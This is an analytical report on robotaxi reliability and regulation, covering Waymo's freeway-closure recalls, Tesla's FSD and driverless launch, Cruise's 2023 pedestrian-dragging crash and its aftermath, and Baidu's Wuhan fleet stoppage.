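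Waymo updated its software the same day to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes," in the words of its recall filing (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). On November 9, three more cars drove into freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones.

On November 11, the DMV barred driverless Waymos from California's freeways under both the company's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A DMV spokesperson told KQED for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that the freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, even after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents.

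The order became public on November 17. It applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. According to Aguilar Prieto, Waymo had offered them only in those three cities, the Bay Area and Los Angeles. It still tests its cars on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

On November 19, Waymo filed a second freeway recall, for 4,488 vehicles. As of November 30, it had no permanent fix and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim remedy. Before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no date for a decision.

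### Why the first fix did not hold

In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognize signs. In its June filing, Waymo attributed the Bay Area entries to software that failed to recognize the construction zone "and/or" wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards. The first is a perception failure and the second is a planning failure, in which a car may detect the cones but drive between them anyway because its software rates the alternative as worse. The filing does not name the other hazards or specify how many of the seven cars each cause affected.

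Waymo did not blame its maps, but part of the remedy was better advance information about closures. That would probably have helped in Phoenix, where the closures were planned. It helps much less when a crew puts out cones early or somewhere other than the scheduled place.

Other parts of the June remedy depended on the car recognizing the closure. The software slowed the car only when it detected a possible construction zone, so a car that misread the cones would not slow down for them. Waymo also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but with the same condition. The traffic break on Interstate 280 was a different situation. Software that tracked every patrol car perfectly could still have treated them as slow traffic and looked for a way around them.

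Closed freeway lanes are therefore marked by signs, cones, barriers, flashing lights and police cars in many different arrangements, many of them rare. The first fix most likely failed because it dealt only with the arrangements that had already caused trouble.

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 13 times in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 times in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. If the June software had cut the failure rate tenfold, the cars should have entered closed lanes about once in the fall period, unless they were driving far more freeway miles. Waymo has not published those miles, so the failure rate could have improved by a smaller amount or worsened.

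The entries also came in bunches. If the three cars of November 5 are among the eight, then 18 of the 24 entries happened on four days. Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so they are more likely than human drivers to misread a row of cones in the same way, and the mistake can repeat until somebody notices. The 24 entries may therefore represent ten or fewer separate failures, too few to measure a trend.

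### Access changed faster than ability

Freeway rides were available for about six months, unavailable for ten weeks, available for 15 weeks and then unavailable again. The software's ability to handle closures almost certainly did not rise and fall with availability. The cars that California banned in November 2026 had two rounds of fixes that the cars carrying the first freeway passengers a year earlier lacked.

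The fault was probably present when the service opened, since Waymo's June filing covers systems produced from March 17, 2022, more than three and a half years before public rides began. In the spring, enough cars met enough closures for the fault to show, and in November the regulator stopped trusting Waymo's remedy. On a chart of freeway rides, these events would look like two collapses in the technology.

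### Other recalls for rare situations

Waymo has recalled its software for several other uncommon situations. These are the recalls from December 2025 to November 2026:

| Filed | Vehicles | Situation | What the car did | Remedy at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | School bus with its stop arm out | Stopped or slowed, then drove on | New software |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Flooded lane on a faster road | Detected the water and slowed, but did not stop | Limits on weather and roads |
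| June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zone | Drove in at speed | New software |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lane | Entered and kept driving | No freeway driving |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Officer directing traffic by hand | Did not stay stopped | New software |

The school-bus fault began with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users intended to do, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars are designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus drove on because the software determined that they were in its way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions. The release made the cars suddenly worse in this one situation, though the new prediction method may have improved their driving elsewhere.

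Waymo sent out a correction between November 5 and November 17, 2025. A complaint quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* described a car that drove on while a student who had crossed in front of it was still in the road, and called the company's updates "clearly not working as intended." In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had failed. Most of the known violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the correction, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). At least one of them, the January case in Austin, happened instead because a remote agent gave the car a wrong answer.

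The flood recall followed a single event on April 20, 2026, when an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, and kept driving. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off such roads when flooding was likely. This made the cars safer immediately by restricting where they could drive, but it did not improve the software.

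The recall over hand signals followed a collision. A Waymo obeyed an officer directing traffic, but something then blocked its view of the officer, and it apparently set off again. Waymo finished updating the fleet on November 6.

In the school-bus, flood and hand-signal cases, the car detected what mattered but responded wrongly. Better recognition alone would not have prevented these failures, which limits how much a perception breakthrough like AlexNet could help with the remaining problems. The software also has to determine which rule overrides another, and to keep treating an officer as in charge after the officer disappears behind a truck.

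Recall dates don't reliably show when the cars improved or got worse. Waymo filed the school-bus recall after it had updated every car. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) shows that an earlier recall, of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025, covered software that Waymo had replaced the previous November. The number of recalls also rises as the fleet grows, because more cars encounter more unusual situations.

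### A good average and an unsolved problem

Waymo called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed to its crash record. That record is strong on city streets, but it doesn't include work-zone entries in which the car hits nobody, so a company could have an excellent average and still fail regularly in work zones.

Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 entries into closures from October 1 to November 9, but that is only mild reassurance. If each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, 11 entries without one would still happen about 5% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because several cars probably entered the same closures. A collision could also do severe harm, since road workers on foot have little protection from a car at freeway speed.

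The argument against the ban is that it sends some passengers back to human drivers. If Waymo's cars crash much less often than people do on ordinary freeway miles, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. Testing this would require comparing Waymo's freeway crash rate with that of human drivers on the same roads, and the company has not published such a comparison.

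## Tesla: years of supervised driving, then cars without a driver

Waymo removed the driver in one suburb and then expanded its territory. Tesla started with software, called Full Self-Driving (FSD), that could drive on almost any road. It sold FSD to customers, told them to watch it constantly, and tried to improve it until nobody had to.

### Cameras and customers

Tesla's cars have cameras but no lidar, and they do not depend on detailed maps. In a 2022 TED interview, Musk argued that people built roads for eyes and brains, so a computer needs cameras and neural networks to use them, according to CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s TED Talk* (2022). Cameras are also cheap enough to put on every car. From 2016, Tesla told buyers that each new car already had the hardware to drive itself. Musk later admitted that cars with the third-generation computer would never be able to do so, according to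 Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving hasn’t improved all year*.

Because Tesla sold FSD to the public, customers had driven 14 billion miles with it by August 27, 2026, including the last billion in 24 days, according to *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles* by the accessory seller Basenor. Something that happens once in 10 million miles would have happened to them about 1,400 times, and to Waymo's driverless cars about 27 times. Waymo still opened its driverless service more than five years before Tesla did, though Tesla's extra miles should be a great advantage in handling the long tail of rare events. Engineers can use a rare event to improve the software only if the car records it and they find it. When an owner takes over, the recording also doesn't show what the car would have done next.

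For years, Tesla's software combined trained perception with hand-written rules for choosing a path. In early 2024, version 12 replaced the rules for city streets with an end-to-end model. Tesla kept the hand-written highway code until the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

### What the owners recorded

Tesla does not publish how often its customers take over from FSD. The best substitute is the FSD Community Tracker, a crowdsourced record run by Elias Martinez, an early FSD tester. Owners use the car's screen to log each problem as they drive, and upload the results later (Hetzner, 2025, *‘Elon is gambling’*). A disengagement counts as critical if the driver took over for safety, for example to avoid an accident or to stop the car running a red light, but not if the driver took over because the car chose the wrong lane.

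The analyst Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, extracted the data behind the tracker's charts in 2026:

| Version | Reached customers | Miles between critical disengagements | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | spring 2024 | 177 | 48–307 |
| 12.5 | summer 2024 | 273 | 229–317 |
| 13.2 | December 2024 | 444 | 218–670 |
| 14.1 | October 2025 | 9,263 | 9,138–9,388 |
| 14.2 | late 2025 | 1,642 | 1,552–1,731 |
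| 14.3 | April 2026 | 1,750 | 1,580–1,920 |

The intervals for version 14 cannot be right. The one for 14.1 gives the rate to within 1.3%, which would take about 21,000 critical disengagements, or nearly 200 million miles of logged driving. Electrek pointed out that in mid-2024 the whole tracker held 150,000 miles, compared with the 1.6 billion that Tesla claimed for FSD at the time.

The contributors are volunteers, mostly enthusiasts, who choose their own routes and decide for themselves what counts as a safety problem. The figure for version 14.3 was 1,750 miles overall but 853 in cities. The results also depend on how the data is filtered. For version 12.5, Electrek got 183 miles from the tracker, and Roth later got 273 from the same tracker. Differences of less than about twofold between versions therefore mean little.

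### The flat year and the jump

Musk had said that version 13 would go five to six times as far between interventions as version 12.5. The tracker showed a gain of 1.6 to 2.7 times. After three months and 33,000 logged miles, version 13 averaged 495 miles per critical disengagement, according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving is stagnating after Elon said it is going exponential*. Version 13.2.9, released in May 2025, averaged 371 miles by the summer, and Hetzner reported about 340 in July.

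The 371 is based on only 13 or 14 events in about 5,000 miles of driving, so the true figure could have been anywhere from about 220 to 700. Despite the apparent decline, the data support little more than a plateau in the first nine months of 2025.

Roth's data also include the share of drives with a critical disengagement in each month, which gives a longer view. These are averages over the same six months of each year:

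| December to May | Drives with a critical disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 7.3% |
| 2023–24 | 6.8% |
| 2024–25 | 5.0% |
| 2025–26 | 1.4% |

The error fell by only about 30% in the first two years of the table, then by about 73% in the last. Between those two periods it rose to 11.4% in August 2025, the highest since December 2023.

The jump in late 2025 was real, but how unusual it was depends on the starting point and the measure. By the method AI Impacts applied to AlexNet, it equals seven years of progress at the earlier pace, a six-year discontinuity. The share was 25% in spring 2022 and fell quickly that year, so including 2022 in the earlier pace shrinks the discontinuity to about a year and a half. The discontinuity disappears if progress is measured in miles per critical disengagement by version, because that figure had already been doubling almost twice a year from version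 12.3 to 13.2.

Version 14 began badly. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* reported that it averaged 732 miles per critical disengagement over its first 4,000 logged miles, and that owners complained of cars pulling over for no reason or jabbing the brakes. The tracker's figure for 14.1 later rose to 9,263 miles. When 14.2 started at 1,642, critics said that FSD had collapsed.

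Roth rejects that reading. Leaving out testers with under 50 miles hardly changed the results, so newcomers do not explain them. Of 17 testers with usable data on both versions 13 and 14, 12 did as well or better on 14. Roth concludes that the peak came from a few early users with unusually clean drives.

This is probably right, but one of the arguments for it is weak. Roth says the share of drives without a critical disengagement "barely moves," going from 99.8% to 98.9%. But the share of drives with one rose from 0.2% to 1.1%, a more than fivefold change, like the fall in miles. The 14.1 data offer better support. Including testers with under 50 miles triples the share of drives with a critical disengagement on that version, from 0.2% to 0.6%, which shows that the peak depended on very few events.

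### Musk's stacked curves

At TED in 2022, Musk explained the stalls as "false dawns," in which engineers think they have the problem under control and then hit a ceiling. He said that progress looks like a series of log curves (Torque News, *An Epic Conversation With Elon Musk, TED2022*). On a call with investors in October 2023, he added that each curve is higher than the last and that enough of them would eventually lead to full self-driving (Insider Monkey, *Tesla, Inc. (NASDAQ:TSLA) Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*).

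On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of effort adds the same amount of improvement, so gains come quickly at first and then seem to stop. If Musk is right, a design improves quickly and then levels off, and only a substantially new design starts another period of fast improvement.

Version 12, the most radical redesign, replaced the hand-written planner, but the tracker shows no gain from it. The best-documented release of version 11 went 208 miles between critical disengagements, compared with 177 for version 12.3 and 209 for version 12.6.4. The last figure is slightly unfair to version 12, because cars with the older computer stayed on it while newer cars moved to later versions. Still, the change brought no first-year jump like AlexNet's. It may have helped later, if versions 13 and 14 could not have improved as much with hand-written rules.

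Version 14 fits Musk's account much better. Musk said it would have about 4.5 times as many parameters and that Tesla had to retrain the whole system. Knijn (2026), in *FSD v14 is the quiet rewrite Tesla wasn't loud about*, calls it a rewrite under an old name. Miles between critical disengagements rose nearly fourfold from version 13, but barely changed from 14.2 to 14.3.

Size alone does not explain the gain, though. Musk had also promised five times as many parameters for version 12.5, which improved on 12.3 by 22% in Electrek's comparison. Some rewrites also bring no improvement. Version 14.3 came with a rewritten compiler, the program that prepares the network to run on the car's chip (S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*). The share of drives with no disengagement of any kind then fell from 83% to 65%, which Roth traces mainly to one faulty release. A compiler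 does not change what a network can learn, so Musk could fairly say that this rewrite did not start a new curve. But the theory can fit any result if people decide which rewrites count after seeing the results.

Version 13's results were also flat from the first measurement, whereas software approaching a ceiling would climb and then level off. We would expect flat results if Tesla's engineers improved the software steadily but gave customers a new model only about once a year, because owners can't record progress that hasn't reached their cars. Electrek offers another explanation, that in 2025 Tesla put its engineers and computers to work on its robotaxi service instead. Neither explanation requires a ceiling. Tesla could settle the matter with its internal test results, but it has not published them.

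In April 2026, Musk said that version 15, with a model ten times as large, would be the real breakthrough, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD v15* (2026). Early users received it on November 21. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* notes that Tesla claims 25 times fewer critical interventions but has given no baseline. Faisal's *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (2026) reports Electrek's estimate that this would mean about 50,000 miles between critical interventions. To confirm that by the rule of three, volunteers would have to log 150,000 miles without a critical disengagement, the same distance the tracker had collected for all versions by mid-2024.

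If the claim holds up, Tesla has gained more than four and a half doublings in one release. Roth had projected that FSD would not reach about 48,000 miles, a level meant to match Waymo's before it removed its drivers, until around 2031. But that projection dated version 13.2.9 to mid-2024, about a year too early. It also used Waymo's 2020 figure of 30,000 miles per disengagement as the threshold, although Waymo had begun driverless testing in 2017, when its California figure was 5,596.

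### From monitors to empty cars

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars, each with an employee in the front seat (Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025)). These safety monitors were there to intervene, so the service was not yet driverless. In July one of them had to stop a car that was about to enter a railroad crossing as a train approached.

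Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026, according to newsletter writer Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026). By July the cars were running without monitors in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, but still had them in the San Francisco Bay Area, where California's rules require them.

Tesla's mileage announcements do not all count the same thing:

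| Date in 2026 | Miles | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | over 380,000 | "Unsupervised" driving, with no monitor in the car |
| September 3 | over 1 million | The same |
| End of September | nearly 2 million | The driverless fleet, as Motorhead reports it |
| December 2 | over 10 million | "Autonomous" driving, which Tesla did not define |

The July figure comes from Tesla's earnings call, which Compton (2026) covered in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. The September 3 figure comes from James (2026), *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the December total may include rides with monitors and testing before the service opened.

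The eight million miles Tesla added in October and November probably include some driven with a monitor. For all of them to be driverless, the fleet would have had to average about 127,000 driverless miles a day, up from about 35,000 a day in September. Kothari puts the whole fleet at just over 1,300 cars, so each would have had to drive about 100 miles a day without a monitor, including the Bay Area cars that have one. That distance is feasible, since Waymo's cars in California average about 170 miles a day, but Tesla's fleet was still growing during those months and some of its cars were not driverless.

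Even the growth in the first three figures reflects the number of cars as well as how well they drive. Mileage more than doubled in the six weeks after July 22 because Tesla put more cars on the road without monitors.

### Crashes with nobody in the front seat

Motorhead, a critic of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes in federal reports from July 2025 through September 2026. Monitors were aboard in 19, and the other 24 involved driverless cars. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, had told investors in July that the driverless cars had "zero notable incidents." They had been in nine reported crashes by the end of that month, so his claim depends on what Tesla considers notable.

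Tesla's 24 crashes in nearly two million miles work out to about 12 per million. Waymo's California cars had about six per million in the third quarter of 2026, counting any contact, however minor. The two sets of reports follow different rules and cover different cities, so the safest conclusion is that Tesla's record does not look better than Waymo's.

Tesla's driverless cars had about 10 crashes per million miles in August and September, down from about 18 through the end of July, although the earlier rate is based on only nine crashes, too few to be sure the rate fell. Motorhead writes that crashes "surged," from three a month in early summer to nine in August and six in September. But the cars also drove more, roughly 1.5 million miles in those two months compared with 0.5 million by the end of July.

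Motorhead mentions one driverless crash that put someone in the hospital. One injury crash in nearly two million miles would be about 0.5 per million, close to Waymo's rate. But with only one crash, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly three per million, and the upper end is not far below Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. Tesla's newest robotaxi, the two-seat Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals. According to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026), it had eight crashes in its first two months of service, but the crash rate can't be calculated without its mileage.

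A remote operator was driving the car in five of the 43 crashes, three of which happened after January 22. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took control. Tesla reported its automated system as "verified engaged" each time, and in two reports it left the remote operator out of the field for who was driving. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a filing that Tesla did classify as a remote-operator collision. Motorhead found no crash in which someone was driving remotely in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

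Remote driving does not by itself disqualify a system from Level 4, as Motorhead concedes. If the car stops safely and a person then moves it, the software has met the standard. These crashes are better evidence of how often Tesla's cars get stuck than of how they behave in traffic. They also show that remote driving adds a risk, because the operator sees the street only through a video link.

### The supervised record

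Tesla also cites its customers' crash record, which covers far more miles. Cars with FSD switched on go 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between crashes that set off an airbag, against an American average that Tesla puts at 699,000, so Tesla claims seven times fewer such crashes. But Teslas that people drive themselves, with automatic braking and similar features, go about 2.1 million miles between such crashes. *特斯拉预告FSD v15安全升级 反应更快、避险更早* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, calculates that FSD's advantage over those cars is only 2.4 to 2.7 times. Tesla calls this comparison within its own fleet the most direct one.

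Even that comparison is between a person with FSD and a person without it, so it cannot show how often FSD would crash without a person supervising. Owners may also switch FSD off in the hardest conditions. Outsiders have trouble checking the worst cases because the public federal records are redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more fatal crashes in which a Tesla driver-assistance system was on.

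### Better software or less proof

Tesla began removing its monitors about three and a half months after version 14 first reached customers. This could mean that a new method suddenly improved the cars' ability and the driverless service followed. The tracker supports the first part of that explanation, since both of its measures improved nearly fourfold within a few months after a flat year. The robotaxis run newer software than customers have. An early build of version 15 was already in them by July, according to Internet Info Agency's *Tesla FSD v15 Early Build Now Running on Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).

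Tesla may instead have accepted driverless operation on weaker evidence than it had once said it needed. Elluswamy had said that driving without supervision would require about 700,000 miles between critical interventions, roughly the distance between collisions for a human driver. When Tesla began removing the monitors, the customer version was averaging about 1,650 miles, some 400 times less, and a fourfold improvement would not close that gap.

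The old target was probably stricter than it needed to be. Tesla's robotaxis, with nobody aboard to take over, have had a reported crash about once every 80,000 miles, while customers make a critical takeover about once every 1,700 miles. Easier streets and better software may explain part of the difference, but many of those takeovers probably didn't prevent a crash.

Even so, Tesla's choices explain most of the gap. Tesla restricted the robotaxis to parts of a few cities, trained the software for those areas, and let remote staff drive a stuck car. It also chose Texas and Florida, which require less of robotaxi companies than California does. Waymo took almost three years to go from its first driverless tests to public driverless service in Phoenix. Tesla took seven months to go from its first rides with monitors to its first rides without them, and within another six months it was driverless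 in six cities. James notes that Tesla has released no detailed safety or disengagement data for those cars.

The second reading therefore explains the launch date better, though the software had to improve before Tesla could take that risk. Some of the old faults remain. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, reports that in August 2026 the driver of a customer's car running version 14.3.7 said it had failed to stop at an active railroad crossing and nearly driven into a train. The robotaxi that made the same kind of mistake in July 2025 had a safety monitor in the front seat to stop it.

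## Cruise and Baidu: two other companies that removed the driver

Two companies decided to run cars without a driver more than three years before Tesla did. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, began selling driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. It lost its permits 16 months later and never carried passengers without a driver again. Baidu, the Chinese search company, opened driverless services in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. It reached about 300,000 rides a week before a failure stopped its cars in Wuhan in March 2026.

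### Cruise's record in San Francisco

Cruise started its paid service with up to 30 cars, which ran only late at night and at no more than 30 mph. For the next 14 months, no other company could charge for driverless rides in the city. Cruise expanded into several other cities in 2023, and that November it recalled 950 cars.

Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared crash rates on San Francisco's streets, leaving out freeways:

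| Who was driving | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Several companies' test cars with safety drivers | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | 0.99 million | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, free rides | 0.46 million | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 0.27 million | 17 | 63.9 |

Cruise's driverless cars crashed about four times as often as Waymo's. Chen and Shladover warn that their samples are small, but luck is unlikely to explain the difference. If the two fleets had crashed at the same rate, Cruise would have had about 24 of the 58 crashes, but it had 44.

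The study may undercount Cruise's miles, though. It counts about 730,000 driverless miles in the city up to August 2023, but by then Cruise had published a crash rate for its first million, which may include miles in other cities. Cruise reported 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers, whose rate a related study estimated at one crash every 15,414 miles. Those figures imply about 23 crashes per million miles for Cruise, or 1.6 times Waymo's rate, and chance could explain a gap that small. Cruise's cars probably crashed more often than Waymo's, by a factor that could be anywhere from 1.6 to four.

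The comparison with Uber drivers is weaker, because robotaxi companies must report every contact to NHTSA, while Uber drivers may not report minor scrapes to Uber. The difference between Waymo and Cruise did not show up in the old disengagement reports, where their rates were similar.

Cruise's cars also used remote assistance often. The company said in November 2023 that a session began every four to five miles and that its cars spent 2% to 4% of their time in sessions. Waymo's California cars stopped for remote assistance about once every 206 miles in the third quarter of 2026. The two figures are three years apart and count different things, since a Cruise car often opened a session before it was certain to need one. Even so, Cruise's cars used remote assistance several times an hour, so their software could not yet cope mostly by itself.

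### The crash of October 2, 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman started across the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what followed from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. The times are in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her:

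| Time | What happened | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk. The software predicts that she will be out of the way in time, and the car keeps accelerating. | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic stops her. | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her, then picks her up only intermittently. | about 18 mph |
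| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. The car does not brake. | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering. | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her, and the software records a side impact. | 18.6 mph |
| +1.8 | The car stops, then sets off again a twentieth of a second later. | 0 mph |
| +8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet. | 0 mph |

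The software failed at prediction before it failed at perception. Almost five seconds before the impact, it forecast that the paths of the Nissan and the woman would meet, but it did not consider that two other road users might collide with each other. The Cruise car therefore did not slow down, and it sped up slightly after the Nissan hit her.

The car had its last chance to avoid the pedestrian when she entered the lane. At 18.4 mph, a car that brakes hard needs about 16 feet to stop, which left the software roughly 0.2 seconds to react. Exponent concluded that braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her, though no human could have responded so quickly. The software took about half a second because it was no longer tracking a pedestrian and only later detected something in the road.

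The car's worst decision was to move again after it had stopped. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after a minor collision, which engineers call reaching a "minimal risk condition." According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent traced the decision to errors about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. One of the car's side cameras showed her legs throughout. The car stopped the second time only because the software treated a wheel spinning against her body as a fault in the car. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving.

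Quinn Emanuel's report stresses that the crash would not have happened without the Nissan's driver, who fled. Koopman answers that other people's mistakes are a normal part of driving and a robotaxi has to respond to them sensibly. Exponent itself accepted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would have checked before driving on. I find Koopman more convincing on the dragging than on the first impact, which many good drivers would also have failed to avoid.

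### The missing footage and the end of Cruise

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees, including chief executive Kyle Vogt, knew that the car had dragged the woman. According to *Cruise report*, a set of notes on Quinn Emanuel's findings, the company planned to disclose this by playing the full video for regulators. City officials watched it and discussed the dragging with Cruise. At the DMV meeting, the internet connection had problems and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. NHTSA received the full video, but Cruise did not discuss the dragging with the agency and left it out of written reports one day and ten days after the crash. Journalists saw a version that ended at impact.

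Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and that its report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. The report is a good source on what Cruise did, but less reliable on how far up the responsibility went.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise said the DMV's reasons included the failure to disclose the dragging. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that Vogt resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and cut 24% of its staff. Cruise returned to a few cities in 2024 with people behind the wheel. That December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition.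 It had spent more than $10 billion on the business.

The suspension was a loss of permission, since Cruise's software was no worse on October 25 than on October 23. Koopman thinks the company's silence arguably forced the shutdown more than the crash did. But there had been earlier signs that the cars were not ready, as they had repeatedly blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. In August 2023, a week after the CPUC voted to let Cruise and Waymo expand, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck and a passenger was hurt. The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that one of them could have prevented the dragging. One severe crash proves little about a failure rate, but together with the crash counts and the constant calls for help, it makes his argument strong.

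### Baidu's Apollo Go

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, began driverless operation on a much smaller scale than Cruise. Its August 2022 permits covered five cars each in Wuhan and Chongqing, during the day, in areas of about 5 and 12 square miles. By 2026 the Wuhan operating area had grown to 3,000 square kilometers, or about 1,160 square miles, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). That is more than three times the size of Waymo's largest operating area.

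Apollo Go's ridership also grew quickly. It gave more than 2.2 million driverless rides in the second quarter of 2025, or about 170,000 a week, as China Daily reported. In the fourth quarter it gave 3.4 million, or about 260,000 a week. Baidu said the busiest week exceeded 300,000, which remains the latest weekly figure it has announced. Waymo was giving more than 450,000 a week in the United States a month later.

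After that, Baidu's average weekly rides fell by roughly half. Its total, including rides with a safety driver, passed 20 million in February 2026. By mid-August it had passed 23 million, according to Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Allowing for rounding, that is between two and four million rides in about 25 weeks, or 80,000 to 160,000 a week.

In its second-quarter results, Baidu (2026) reported 28 cities and more than 240 million driverless kilometers (about 150 million miles) but gave no ride count. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, gives 34 million kilometers of automated driving for the third quarter, about 21 million miles. Waymo drove about one and a half times as far in California alone. Baidu describes its safety record as "outstanding" but gives no crash count, so a comparison like Chen and Shladover's cannot include its cars.

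### A hundred cars stopped at once

The decline followed a failure on the night of March 31, 2026, when Baidu's cars stopped in the middle of main roads and elevated highways across Wuhan. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) puts the number of stopped cars at 80 to 100, and the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu puts it at 100 or more. Several drivers hit stationary robotaxis from behind. One passenger spent almost two hours on an elevated road before traffic police arrived; neither the emergency button nor the car's telephone had brought help. The police reported no injuries.

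According to 凤凰网, the cars had lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers and performed their minimal-risk maneuver, which was to stop where they were. Baidu had not published the cause by September. If the report is right, Baidu's cars stopped on fast roads when they should have pulled over, whereas the Cruise car moved when it should have stayed still. Neither stopping nor pulling over is safe in every situation, so the software has to recognize which situation it is in.

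Miles between failures is a poor measure of the risk that a whole fleet will stop at once. Each car might go years without a serious mistake of its own, but a single fault in a shared system can stop them all. Waymo's cars showed the same weakness when San Francisco's traffic signals lost power in December 2025.

Baidu suspended service throughout Wuhan the next day. China then stopped issuing new robotaxi permits for several months and resumed in July, according to San Vicente (2026), *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. One of the first new permits went to a competitor, Momenta, for tests in Shenzhen, according to Tessier (2026), *Robotaxis en Chine*. A draft national standard would require cars to handle a lost connection on their own. In early August Apollo Go returned to three Wuhan districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily describes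 the reopened roads as simple suburban routes away from the busy center, and some customers there waited a long time without getting a car.

### Comparing the dates

These are the dates on which five companies first opened a driverless service to the public:

| Company | Place | Date | Needed a new permit at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Phoenix suburbs | October 2020 | no |
| Cruise | San Francisco | June 2022 (paid rides) | yes |
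| Baidu | Wuhan and Chongqing | August 2022 | yes |
| Pony.ai | Beijing | March 2023 | yes |
| Tesla | Austin | January 2026 | no |

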